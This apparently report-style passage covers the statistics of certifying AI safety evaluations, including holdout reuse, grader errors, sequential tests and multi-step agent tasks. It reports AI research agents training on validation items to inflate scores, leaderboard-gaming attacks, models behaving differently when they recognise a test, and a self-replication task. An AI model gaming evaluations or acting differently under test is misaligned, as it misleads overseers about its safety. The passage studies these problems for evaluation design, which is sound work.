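Adding noise to the answers is another way to protect a test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, which lets the developer use one set of items freely while the evaluator keeps another hidden. For each candidate, the method compares the pass rates on the two sets. If the rates are close, it returns the one from the developer's set, which reveals very little about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a randomly perturbed cut-off, it returns the hidden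 rate plus noise and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise makes the method differentially private, which means that replacing any one hidden item barely changes the probability of any answer. The developer therefore can't learn enough about individual items to fit a candidate to them. To keep m answers within α of the true rates with probability 1 − δ, the number of hidden items must be of order

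$$\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\alpha^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\alpha}}\right\}$$

The required number of items grows mainly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so candidates that overfit the developer's own items increase it the most. But the constants are so large that, for 50 candidates, an error of 5 points, δ = 0.05 and a budget of one, the explicit version of the theorem requires about 5.1 million items.

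A developer can avoid these problems by testing the final model on new items, as when choosing from a fixed list. If the model fails and the developer submits a retrained one, the retrained model also needs new items, and the total error probability across all submissions must stay at or below δ. Giving the j-th submission an error level of δ/(j(j + 1)) ensures this, however many submissions follow. For a zero-pass certificate at a 1% threshold, the tenth submission then needs 766 items instead of the 299 needed at error level δ.

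### Overfitting in practice

Researchers have reused standard benchmarks for years with less overfitting than the worst case suggests. Bertran and colleagues summarise two large 2019 studies. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. In the other, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

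Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder. Similarity between models, discussed earlier, may also help. But these studies are more reassuring for rankings than for certificates, because a ranking stays the same if every model's accuracy drops by the same amount, whereas a certificate depends on the absolute rate. The accuracy drops may reflect harder new images rather than overfitting, but either way the old score was a poor guide to the rate on the new set.

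Bertran and colleagues tested the reuse of validation sets by having AI research agents run up to several hundred experiments per task on eight datasets. When the agents saw only scores, their results on the reused validation set stayed close to those on a hidden set. One-bit feedback worked as well as full scores. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden-set result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Ordinary research habits therefore seem to offer some protection, but an agent with a strong incentive and access to the items can easily defeat it.

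Language-model leaderboards also give developers more than a single score to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study leaderboards that report several criteria, as safety suites do when they score each kind of harm separately. A candidate can become the best under some weighting of the criteria without improving the overall average, so the Ladder has to release information more often. They prove that the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √k, which is also what the best noisy methods need to answer k arbitrary adaptive questions. On the order of ln k criteria are enough to reach that level.

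They also ran the router attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks, with between 2,048 and 32,768 random routers. In one version, the attacker saw an average score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks.

| Average over four benchmarks | Only record averages | Task-by-task scores |
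|---|---|---|
| Gap between reported and held-out best score (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacks whose final router came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development causes the same damage.

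Developers can raise their scores without a clever attack. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Submitting several variants privately and retracting the weaker scores raised the published score, even when the variants were identical. Using several accounts also weakens the Ladder. When a participant holds M accounts, keeping the error within ε takes on the order of M/ε³ items, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

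### Items seen in training

Test items can also appear in a model's training data, which raises its score if it memorises the answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this by training versions of BART, a small language model, on public test items. One scored 92.0% on the knowledge test MMLU, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 80.9%.

On a test of hazardous knowledge, memorised answers count as passes and make the model look more dangerous than it is. If training on the items can only raise the chance of passing each one, the chance of false certification stays at or below δ. However, the test has less power, since a safe model may fail certification because it was trained on the questions.

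The opposite happens if the developer trains the model to refuse the test's harmful requests or to answer its hazardous questions wrongly. The model may then fail those items but still pass similar new ones. Suppose a model passes 25% of new items but refuses 50 items on a 100-item test because its safety training included them. In the earlier example with a 20% threshold, a model could be certified with up to 13 passes. This model would meet that limit 64% of the time, compared with 0.2% on a new 100-item test.

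Refusal training is a problem only to the extent that it fails to generalise. If it also lowers the pass rate on new requests, the true rate falls, and that improvement should count. An evaluator who knows that training included at most a fifth of the items could count only the other four fifths towards the sample size. A zero-pass certificate at a 1% threshold would then require 374 items instead of 299. This adjustment assumes that the training items were chosen at random. If the developer trained on items the model used to pass, the remaining ones are unrepresentative.

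### Testing without fresh items

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on a random sample of items, when the developer may have trained on all of those items in any way. Talwar proves that the evaluator can accurately estimate the true score only if a small number of inputs account for most of the distribution.

He calls such distributions amenable. Formally, a distribution D is amenable with parameters a₁, a₂, … if, for every t, there is a set Uₜ of at most t inputs such that

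$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \notin U_t] \le a_t$$

and the parameters come arbitrarily close to zero. Words are an example. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, the 1,000 most common words make up nearly three quarters of the text and the 100,000 most common nearly 99%. For that distribution, a₁₀₀₀ is a little over 0.25 and a₁₀₀₀₀₀ a little over 0.01.

For a pass/fail score, Talwar's method estimates the pass rate to within 3α + aₖ, except with probability 2δ, from

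$$n = \frac{k\ln(k/\delta)}{\alpha} + \frac{2\left(k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\alpha^2}$$

items. If 1,000 inputs make up the entire distribution, an estimate within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 5.7 million items.

A one-sided certificate needs fewer items, but the number still grows with k. If the model always treats the same input alike, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of passes over k inputs, and a developer who has seen the test could choose any of them. The earlier union bound for fine-tunes stored in k bits therefore applies. With 1,000 inputs and an observed margin of 5 points, it requires about 139,000 items, compared with 600 for a model that has not seen the test items. Talwar shows that dependence on k is unavoidable. Some inputs appear in the sample less often than their true probability implies, and a model that passes exactly those inputs scores too low.

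The impossibility proof compares two models that behave identically on every item in the sample. For example, both might refuse every test item, but one refuses all other harmful requests while the other complies with them. The evaluator gets the same data from both models, so has to give both the same estimate. For at least one of them, that estimate is wrong by at least half the probability of drawing an input outside the sample. Harmful requests written in free text rarely repeat word for word, so that probability is close to one.

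Talwar notes that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 kinds of task, which suggests that some distributions may be concentrated once similar inputs are grouped. But grouping helps only if the model treats all requests in a group alike, and a model trained on particular test items may not. Another of Talwar's methods lets the evaluator estimate concentration from the sample instead of assuming it. The method gives an upper bound that is valid for every distribution, though the bound is useless when the distribution is spread out.

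If the evaluator can query the model on new inputs and a grader can recognise a harmful answer without an answer key, fresh requests are enough and the ordinary sample sizes apply again. If scoring requires correct answers that only the old items have, new queries alone are not enough. Talwar's solution uses a self-corrector, a procedure that queries the model on several related inputs and works out the correct output under the nearest rule in some known class. The evaluator checks that rule against the old answers and uses fresh inputs to measure how often the model departs from it. Self-correctors exist for certain mathematical functions, such as testing whether a selected set of bits has an odd sum, but Talwar gives none for open-ended questions.

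### Repeated looks

An evaluator may want to stop a test early because items are expensive. No correction is needed if the test stops early only when the evaluator abandons certification. For example, a zero-pass test can end at the first pass, which takes about 20 items on average for a model with a 5% pass rate. Stopping early to certify does require a correction, because each additional look at the results is another opportunity to certify an unsafe model by chance.

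In the earlier example with a 1% threshold, a model exactly at the threshold had a 5% chance of being certified by a 299-item test that allowed no passes. Extending the test to 473 items after one pass raised that chance to 7.6%. A third look at 628 items, allowing two passes, raises it to 9.3%, and a fourth at 773 items, allowing three, to 10.7%. With unlimited items and looks, the evaluator would eventually certify the model with probability one.

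The simplest correction splits δ across looks planned in advance. With four looks at 1.25% each, the union bound keeps the total error probability at or below 5%, and a zero-pass result needs 437 items instead of 299. This is somewhat more than necessary, because successive looks share results, so a model that scores low by chance at one look often does so at the next.

### Wald's sequential test

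Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, allows a look after every item. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the developer expects a true rate of 10%. After each item, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between the two rates:

$$L = \left(\frac{0.10}{0.20}\right)^{\text{passes}} \left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{\text{items not passed}}$$

A pass halves L, and any other result multiplies it by 1.125. The evaluator certifies the model when L reaches 1/δ = 20 and stops without certifying it when L falls to β = 0.2, the allowed probability of a missed certification.

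For a model exactly at the threshold, L's expected value after the next item equals its current value, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1. For higher pass rates, L tends to fall. Since L starts at 1, it has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 in either case, by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence. The evaluator can therefore check L after every item without exceeding δ. The same argument applied to 1/L limits the chance of failing to certify a model with a 10% pass rate to 20%.

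This test certifies a model after 26 items if it has passed none, after 33 if it has passed one, or after 40 if it has passed two. A test of fixed size could certify the model with no passes in 14 items or one pass in 22, but only if the evaluator had chosen that size beforehand.

The earlier lower bound of about 52 items for this example also applies to the average number of items a sequential test needs when the model's true rate is 10%. A fixed test needs about 83 items for the same error probabilities. A sequential test can average close to 52 because it stops once the evidence is strong enough. It usually needs a few more, since L tends to overshoot its boundary on the last item. For a model exactly at the threshold, the minimum average is about 30.

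A single run can still need more than 83 items. The evaluator can set a maximum number of items and withhold the certificate if the test reaches it, which lowers the power but doesn't increase the risk of false certification. Expecting the wrong pass rate also affects only the test's power and length.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each number of items, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator can stop at any point, for any reason, and use the current bound. Unlike Wald's test, a confidence sequence does not have to be designed around one expected pass rate.

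Averaging L over many possible pass rates below the threshold produces one such sequence. Each ratio satisfies Ville's inequality, so their average does too. With a 1% threshold and equal weight on every rate from 0 to 1%, a zero-pass result is enough after 449 items. Being able to check the result after every item therefore requires 150 more items than the fixed test.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, use a version of Hoeffding's inequality instead. In its one-sided form, the true pass rate exceeds the observed rate by less than

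$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1+\log_2 n) + \ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every n at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof groups the looks into blocks, each covering a doubling of the number of items, and gives later blocks smaller shares of δ. After n items there have been about log₂ n blocks, so the correction grows only with the logarithm of a logarithm. Even so, this bound requires 3,514 items at an observed margin of 5 points, compared with 600 for a fixed test.

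Wang and colleagues prove that an evaluator can reach a margin of error ε with a number of items of order

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in general. The iterated logarithm, ln ln(1/ε), is the price of not knowing ε beforehand, as when the evaluator must test until the score is clearly on one side of τ. It is 1.1 for ε = 5% and 1.9 for ε = 0.1%, so for most tests the constants in the bound matter more.

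Their algorithm, Cer-Eval, tries to save further items by grouping those on which the model is likely to score similarly. Scores vary less within such groups, and the algorithm draws the next item from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. They tested it on four language models, including GPT-4o. When the target error was 1.5 times the error from scoring the whole benchmark, Cer-Eval saved 30–40% of the items on MMLU and the mathematics test MATH, but only 10% on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of models' answers.

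These savings are relative to scoring every item, which is a weak baseline. An evaluator who knew the target in advance could use Hoeffding's inequality to plan a fixed test with 1/1.5², or 44%, of the items. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, that is about 6,240, while Cer-Eval used roughly 8,400 to 9,800. Cer-Eval has an advantage when the evaluator can't set the target beforehand.

The proof also assumes a known grouping, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which regroups the items as scores arrive. Wang and colleagues observed no errors beyond the stated margins with that version. The method is a poor choice for thresholds near zero. With one group, no passes and δ = 0.05, its formula requires about 14,300 items to reach a 1% margin of error, while the averaged likelihood ratio certifies a rate below 1% after 449.

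## Grading errors and the step from the test to deployment

Every calculation so far has assumed that the grader scores each answer correctly and that the test items resemble the requests the model will receive in deployment. But graders make mistakes, and users rarely send different kinds of requests in the same proportions as the test. Users can also try more than once.

### How grading errors change the threshold

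Developers often use a language model as the grader, because people are too slow and expensive to read thousands of answers. Suppose the grader marks a true pass as a pass with probability a, and wrongly marks a non-pass as a pass with probability b. The expected share of items marked as passes, called the marked rate here, is

$$r = ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

If a is larger than b, this rate rises with the true pass rate p. The true pass rate is therefore below the threshold τ exactly when r is below a corrected threshold:

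$$\tau' = b + (a-b)\,\tau, \qquad \tau' - r = (a-b)(\tau - p)$$

Grading errors multiply the margin by a − b. The number of items required by Hoeffding's formula is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1/(a − b)². With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, a margin of 5 points shrinks to 4.25, and the required number of items rises from 600 to 830.

False positives increase the required sample size far more when the threshold is low. With the same grader and a 1% threshold, the corrected threshold is 5.85%, while a model that never passes still has a marked rate of 5%. Telling those two rates apart at δ = 0.05 with 80% power takes about 4,490 items, compared with 299 for a perfect grader. Missed passes increase the sample size much less. If a grader misses 10% of passes but never marks a non-pass as a pass, 332 items with none marked are enough.

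Some evaluators skip the correction and compare the marked rate with τ directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the marked rate is too high when the true rate is below b/(1 − a + b) and too low when it is above. Skipping the correction is therefore cautious if τ is below that point but dangerous if τ is above it.

The grader examined in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) shows both effects. People judged 146 of 5,000 grading decisions to involve a harmful response. The grader caught 70 of these and wrongly flagged 233 of the other 4,854, so a is 0.48 and b is 0.048. Overall, it flagged 6.1% of cases, while people judged 2.9% to be harmful. Its changeover point is 8.4%. At a threshold of 20%, a model with a true pass rate of 35% would have a marked rate of 20%, so a large enough uncorrected test would certify almost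 any model with a true pass rate below 35%.

Published error rates need checking before they go into the formula. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a safety grader with human labels on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These are 10 and 26 errors divided by all 270 responses. The formula requires false positives divided by the number of safe responses and false negatives divided by the number of unsafe ones, which are roughly 75 and 195 based on the reported precision. Both error rates are then about 13%. For a 20% threshold, the reported rates give a corrected threshold of 21% instead of 28%. In this case the mistake makes certification harder, but overstating the false positive rate would make it too easy.

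### The test in *Noisy but Valid*

An evaluator rarely knows a and b. Feng and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a small sample of responses that both people and the grader have labelled. The grader alone then labels a much larger set of n responses. If the calibration set contains m₁ true passes and m₀ non-passes, the test certifies the model when the marked rate on the large set is below

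$$c = \hat\tau' - z_\delta\sqrt{\frac{\hat\tau'(1-\hat\tau')}{n} + \frac{\tau^2\,\hat a(1-\hat a)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\tau)^2\,\hat b(1-\hat b)}{m_0}}$$

Hats mark estimates, and z_δ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The first term under the square root accounts for random variation in the large set. The other two account for errors in estimating a and b, and more grader labels cannot reduce those two terms.

Feng and colleagues describe this as a finite-sample guarantee against false certification. Their theorem limits the probability to δ plus a remainder of order

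$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_0}}$$

with an unspecified constant. With 25 true passes in the calibration set, the middle term alone is 0.2, four times the intended error level of 0.05. The guarantee is therefore approximate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases.

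The approximation worked well in their simulations, which used 100 human labels, 10,000 grader labels, a 25% threshold and 1,000 trials per setting. False certifications stayed within the 5% limit, even when they raised b to 0.75 and kept a at 0.95. The limit also held on two collections of toxic comments and on safety labels for responses from the model Alpaca-7B, with graders of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method is much better suited to a threshold of 25% than to one of 1%, where 100 human labels would contain about one true pass.

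Feng and colleagues' worked examples show how much estimates from a small calibration set can vary. They calibrated the same grader on the same hate-speech classifier with four different sets of 25 tweets, and got estimates of b of 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. The 53% estimate raised the corrected threshold from 30% to 67%, and the classifier passed the test with a true error rate of 41%. They picked these examples to illustrate different outcomes, so the examples don't indicate how often such errors occur.

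An evaluator can get an exact guarantee by replacing the estimates of a and b with lower confidence bounds. The corrected threshold, (1 − τ)b + τa, rises with both a and b, so these bounds can only make it stricter. The evaluator splits δ between the bounds and the final test, and can always use zero as a valid lower bound for b.

For low thresholds, it is often better to have people check every response that the grader flags. This removes the false positives, if the reviewers are right, and leaves only the missed passes. Suppose the grader caught 90 of 100 known passes. The 97.5% lower bound on a is then 82.4%, and a test with no confirmed passes needs

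$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln(1 - 0.824 \times 0.01)}, \quad \text{or 446 items}$$

to certify a rate below 1% at δ = 0.05. The grader from *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* flagged 303 of 5,000 cases, so reviewing its flags would take about a sixteenth of the work of reviewing everything.

### When human labels alone are cheaper

The calibration labels could also serve as a small test by themselves, with no grader. Feng and colleagues prove that, when both sets are large, the grader adds power only if

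$$(a-b)^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{\tau^2 a(1-a)}{p} + \frac{(1-\tau)^2\, b(1-b)}{1-p}\right]$$

The table applies the same variances to a model with a 15% pass rate, tested against a 25% threshold at δ = 0.05 and 80% power. It assumes a = 0.95 and free, unlimited grader labels.

| Method | Human labels needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 103 |
| Grader with b = 5% | 40 |
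| Grader with b = 25% | 182 |
| Grader with b = 50% | 566 |

The good grader cuts the number of human labels needed by more than half, but 40 labels would include only about six true passes, too few for the normal approximation behind these figures to be reliable. The other two graders increase the number of labels needed, because measuring their mistakes takes so many.

At a 1% threshold, even the grader with b = 5% isn't worth using this way. For a model that never passes, the evaluator would need about 3,550 human labels to measure b precisely enough, even if a were already known. People could certify the same model by grading 299 responses themselves. In general, to be worth using, the grader must have a false positive rate below the model's pass rate. For a model with a 0.5% pass rate and a 1% threshold, the inequality requires b to be below about 0.36%.

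Prediction-powered inference starts from the pass rate in the human-labelled set and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's marked rates on the large set and on the small one. Feng and colleagues found that it usually had more power than their own test with the same labels, but they prefer theirs because it shows how good the grader is. Neither method came close to an ideal test that uses the exact values of a and b. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) narrows this gap by assuming known limits on the grader's error rates, but if the limits are wrong, the certificate can be wrong too.

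### Calibrating a grader on another model

A safe model produces few passes, so an evaluator may have to measure *a* on responses from a less safe model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of passes differs between the calibration set and the test. The grader's error rates must be the same in both, so they can depend only on whether a response is a pass, not on which model wrote it.

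Measured error rates often break this condition. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one grader mark biology answers from two models. The value of a − b was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. By the 1/(a − b)² rule, testing Gemma would take about 8.5 times as many items as testing Qwen.

Grading errors can also change when a developer adds a feature to the same system. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a grader wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses from agents without memory of earlier tasks, and 112 of 678 from agents with memory. If an evaluator calibrated the grader on responses from agents with memory and then tested an agent without memory against a 20% threshold, the corrected threshold would be 33%. An agent with a true pass rate of up to 31% could still score below it. An evaluator should therefore take the calibration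 labels for b from the model under test, which is easy because a safe model produces many non-passes.

### From test items to real requests

Kaur points out that a test limits the pass rate in use only if some assumption links the two. To prove this, suppose a model gives harmful answers only to requests in some group A. If A makes up almost none of the test distribution, the model will almost certainly pass no items. If nearly all real requests belong to A, the pass rate in use will be close to 100%. The test data would be the same whether or not real users send such requests, so no number of items can rule out a high pass rate in use.

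Kaur also measured how much two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from real requests. She compared them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, representing the text numerically in two ways, one based on word frequencies and the other on a neural network. The average similarity was 0.18 and 0.19 among benchmark prompts, but 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. By another distance measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

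These benchmarks don't represent ordinary use and were never meant to. Kaur points out that they might still resemble what real attackers send, but she knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could show whether they do. A similarity score also can't be turned into a bound on the pass rate, because two prompts with nearly the same wording can get very different answers.

One usable assumption is that no kind of input is more than W times as common in use as in the test. Let tᵢ and uᵢ be the shares of kind i in the test and in use, and pᵢ the model's pass rate on that kind. Then

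$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_i u_i p_i \le W\sum_i t_i p_i = W p_{\text{test}}$$

Certifying that the pass rate on the test distribution is below τ/W therefore certifies that the rate in use is below τ. If the model passes no items, the number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to W. For a 1% threshold and W = 10, the evaluator needs 2,995 items instead of 299.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) has data for calculating W in a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the mixture that stood in for deployment. If the pool and the mixture differed in no other way, W would be 18.18/6.25, or about 2.9, and a 1% threshold would require 870 items.

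W is infinite if real users send some kind of input that the test leaves out. If such inputs make up at most a share v of use, the evaluator can assume the worst about them, which gives

$$p_{\text{use}} \le W p_{\text{test}} + v$$

With W = 10, v = 0.5% and a 1% threshold, the test has to certify a rate below 0.05%, which takes 5,990 items with no passes. If v is 1% or more, no test of this kind can certify the model.

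*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) adds a distance to the test rate instead of multiplying it by a ratio. The rate in deployment is at most the test rate plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and deployment distributions give to the same set of inputs. This works for high thresholds. If the distance is 5 points, certifying a rate below 15% on the test covers a 20% threshold in deployment. For a 1% threshold, the distance would have to be under 1 point, so the ratio is usually the better choice.

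Usage logs can support an estimate of W for ordinary users. Estimating W for attackers is harder because they search for prompts that work. In one test by Schwarzer and Niekum, the mildest family of prompts had less than a 0.7% chance of making a model leak a password, while optimised attacks had more than a 50% chance for 25 of 40 passwords. If an attacker can choose between these methods, a certificate has to bound the highest score over elicitation methods instead of an average over inputs.

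The ratio also holds only if the model treats each kind of input the same way in the test and in use. A new system prompt or tool can change the pᵢ while the inputs stay the same, and reweighting the test items cannot correct for that. *Available Guardrails* found that monitoring is slow to detect such changes. With 2,000 checks, it detected a shift in 2.5% of outcomes only 11.3% of the time. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

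### Many attempts at the same harm

The harm may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one pass in B attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ. Keeping this below ε requires

$$p < 1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/B} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

For 100 attempts and a 1% limit, the pass rate must be below about 0.01%. Certifying that at δ = 0.05 takes 29,808 items by the zero-pass formula. At the same δ, B attempts and a limit of ε require about 3B/ε items, so a million attempts with a 1% limit would require about 300 million.

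If each attempt has a pass probability of at most p, the union bound implies that the chance of any pass in B attempts is at most Bp, even if the attempts are not independent. But someone who learns from each failure may have a better chance on later attempts than the test measured.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing whole campaigns. Each item is a series of 100 attempts by a red team that adapts between attempts, and the item counts as a pass if any attempt succeeds. Certifying a campaign pass rate below 1% takes 299 independent campaigns with no success. That is 29,900 attempts, almost the same number as before, and the certificate covers adaptation by attackers like those in the red team. Evaluators have little reason to prefer single attempts when the attacks are automated.

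### Tasks with several milestones

Some dangerous tasks have many steps. For example, an AI agent might have to acquire money, rent a server and copy itself there. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so evaluators may divide it into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one and record whether it passes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a test certifies if the agent passes no milestone.

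An agent's chance of finishing a task with several milestones depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose the task has k milestones and the agent gets B attempts, each at a single milestone and with success probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about Bpᵏ when that number is small. If it keeps all its progress, it needs only k successes in total, and its chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which is much larger when B is large.

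Checkpoints in between divide the task into s segments. A failure erases progress in the current segment but not in earlier ones. Whatever the success probabilities pᵢ of the milestones, the chance of finishing satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{finish within } B \text{ attempts}) \le C\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i, \qquad C = \binom{B-k+s}{s}$$

The proof relies on the fact that an agent must make one uninterrupted run of successes through each segment to complete the task. If the task has a single segment of four milestones, the run can end on any attempt from 4 to B, which gives B − 3 possibilities. With s segments, there are C possible combinations of end points. In each combination the runs occupy separate attempts, so the chance that they all succeed is at most the product of the pᵢ. By the union bound, the chance of completing the task is at most C times that product.

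The evaluator then needs enough failures to show that the product is small. Suppose the agent fails n times at every milestone. For a given product, this result is most likely when all the pᵢ are equal, so that is the case the test has to rule out. The chance of finishing is certified as below ε if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-k\ln\left(1-(\varepsilon/C)^{1/k}\right)}$$

The table shows the requirement for 100 attempts, ε = 1% and δ = 0.05.

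| Task | Failures needed at each milestone | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One milestone | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| Four, all progress kept | 106 | 424 |
| Four, with a checkpoint halfway | 20 | 80 |
| Four, every failure resets everything | 8 | 32 |

The savings are large because the formula multiplies the success probabilities. If an agent has at most a 10% chance at each of four milestones, it has at most a 0.01% chance of passing all four. The number of failures needed also grows more slowly with the number of attempts, B. When B is large, allowing 16 times as many attempts multiplies the number of failures needed by 16 if the agent keeps all its progress, by 4 if there is a checkpoint halfway, and by 2 if the agent resets fully.

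Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, in which the agent failed ten times at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". At δ = 0.025, those 40 failures show that the product of the four probabilities is at most about 0.006%. If every failure resets everything, the chance of finishing is below 1% for up to 169 attempts:

$$(169-3) \times 0.0000602 < 0.01$$

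A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record covers only 10 attempts. If a developer reports such a result without saying how much progress a failure erases, the number of covered attempts is uncertain by a factor of more than 16.

All of these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success probability measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's chance of achieving that milestone in deployment, after every possible history. The test cannot check this assumption, which fails if the agent learns from its failures or reaches a milestone in a better position than the evaluator prepared. The bound also requires that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route to the goal.

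Multiplying the success rates for separate milestones can give the wrong answer when success at each has a shared cause. Suppose 1% of attackers have a method that gets the agent through every milestone, and everyone else always fails. Separate tests with randomly chosen attackers would find a 1% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% chance of completing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 1%, because an attacker who gets through the first milestone always gets through the second. Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. For a task short enough to run from start to finish, complete campaigns are therefore the safer basis for a certificate, even though they require many more attempts.

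## Worked calculations for a planned and for published evaluations

A developer often faces several complications in the same test. Each one raises the number of items needed, and the increases roughly multiply.

### One plan from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to certify that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 20% of requests. The developer expects a true pass rate of 10%, sets δ = 0.05 and wants 80% power. For one model chosen in advance, with independent items and perfect grading, the normal approximation from "How many independent items one fixed model needs" gives

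$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 \times 0.4 + 0.842 \times 0.3)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 83$$

Now suppose the developer has 20 checkpoints and will submit whichever scores lowest. The Bonferroni correction from "Testing many models or many prompts on the same items" lowers the error level for each checkpoint to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which has a normal quantile of 2.807:

$$n \approx \frac{(2.807 \times 0.4 + 0.842 \times 0.3)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 189$$

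Next, a language model takes over the grading. It is right 90% of the time, both on passes and on non-passes. By the formula in "Grading errors and the step from the test to deployment", the threshold for the share of answers marked as passes becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 26%. The developer expects a marked rate of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 18%, so the margin shrinks from 10 points to 8. The standard deviations rise to 0.439 and 0.384:

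$$n \approx \frac{(2.807 \times 0.439 + 0.842 \times 0.384)^2}{0.08^2} \approx 378$$

Finally, the items come in clusters of five, and the marked scores within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect from "Items that depend on one another" is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which raises the requirement to about 680 items in 136 clusters.

The table compares these figures with more precise calculations.

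| Test | Normal approximation | Recalculated | Most passes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, perfect grading | 83 | 82 | 10 |
| Lowest of 20 checkpoints | 189 | 179 | 21 |
| With the imperfect grader | 378 | 363 | 71 marked |
| With clusters of five | 680 | about 660 | 130 marked |

The first three recalculated figures come from the exact binomial distribution. The last comes from the beta-binomial model with a saddlepoint approximation, which is accurate for tail probabilities of sums of many independent terms. The normal approximation overstates the required sample size by less than 6%, so it is good enough for planning.

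In the final test, the developer can certify a checkpoint if the grader marks at most 130 of its 660 answers (19.7%) as passes. After correction for grading errors, this is a pass rate of about 12%. A checkpoint therefore has to score at least about 8 points below the threshold, even with 660 answers.

### Costs left out of the plan

The calculation treats the grader's error rates as known, but the developer has to estimate them from answers that people have also labelled. If the developer draws those answers at random from a model with a 10% pass rate, the plan needs at least 208 human labels, even with unlimited graded answers. With 400 human labels, it needs about 790 graded answers if they are independent, or about 1,420 if they come in clusters of five.

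If people graded every answer, 189 independent answers from a checkpoint would be enough. The automated grader therefore saves no human work on a single checkpoint. It can save work across 20 checkpoints, because one set of human labels may be reused for all of them, but only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on each.

The developer also has to generate 660 answers from every checkpoint, or 13,200 in total. If new clusters are easy to create, writing 363 unrelated items is better than writing 660 clustered ones, and the developer then doesn't need to know the correlation.

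A better plan is to use the grader only to choose a checkpoint. The developer then tests that checkpoint on 82 new, independent items, and people grade the answers. The result no longer needs correcting for the 20 checkpoints or for the grader. If the chosen checkpoint has a true pass rate of 10%, it has an 81% chance of being certified.

None of these plans accounts for differences between the test and real use. If some kind of harmful request could be twice as common in real use as in the test, the developer would have to certify a rate below 10% on the test. A model with a true rate of 10% could not be reliably certified as below that limit, however many items the test included.

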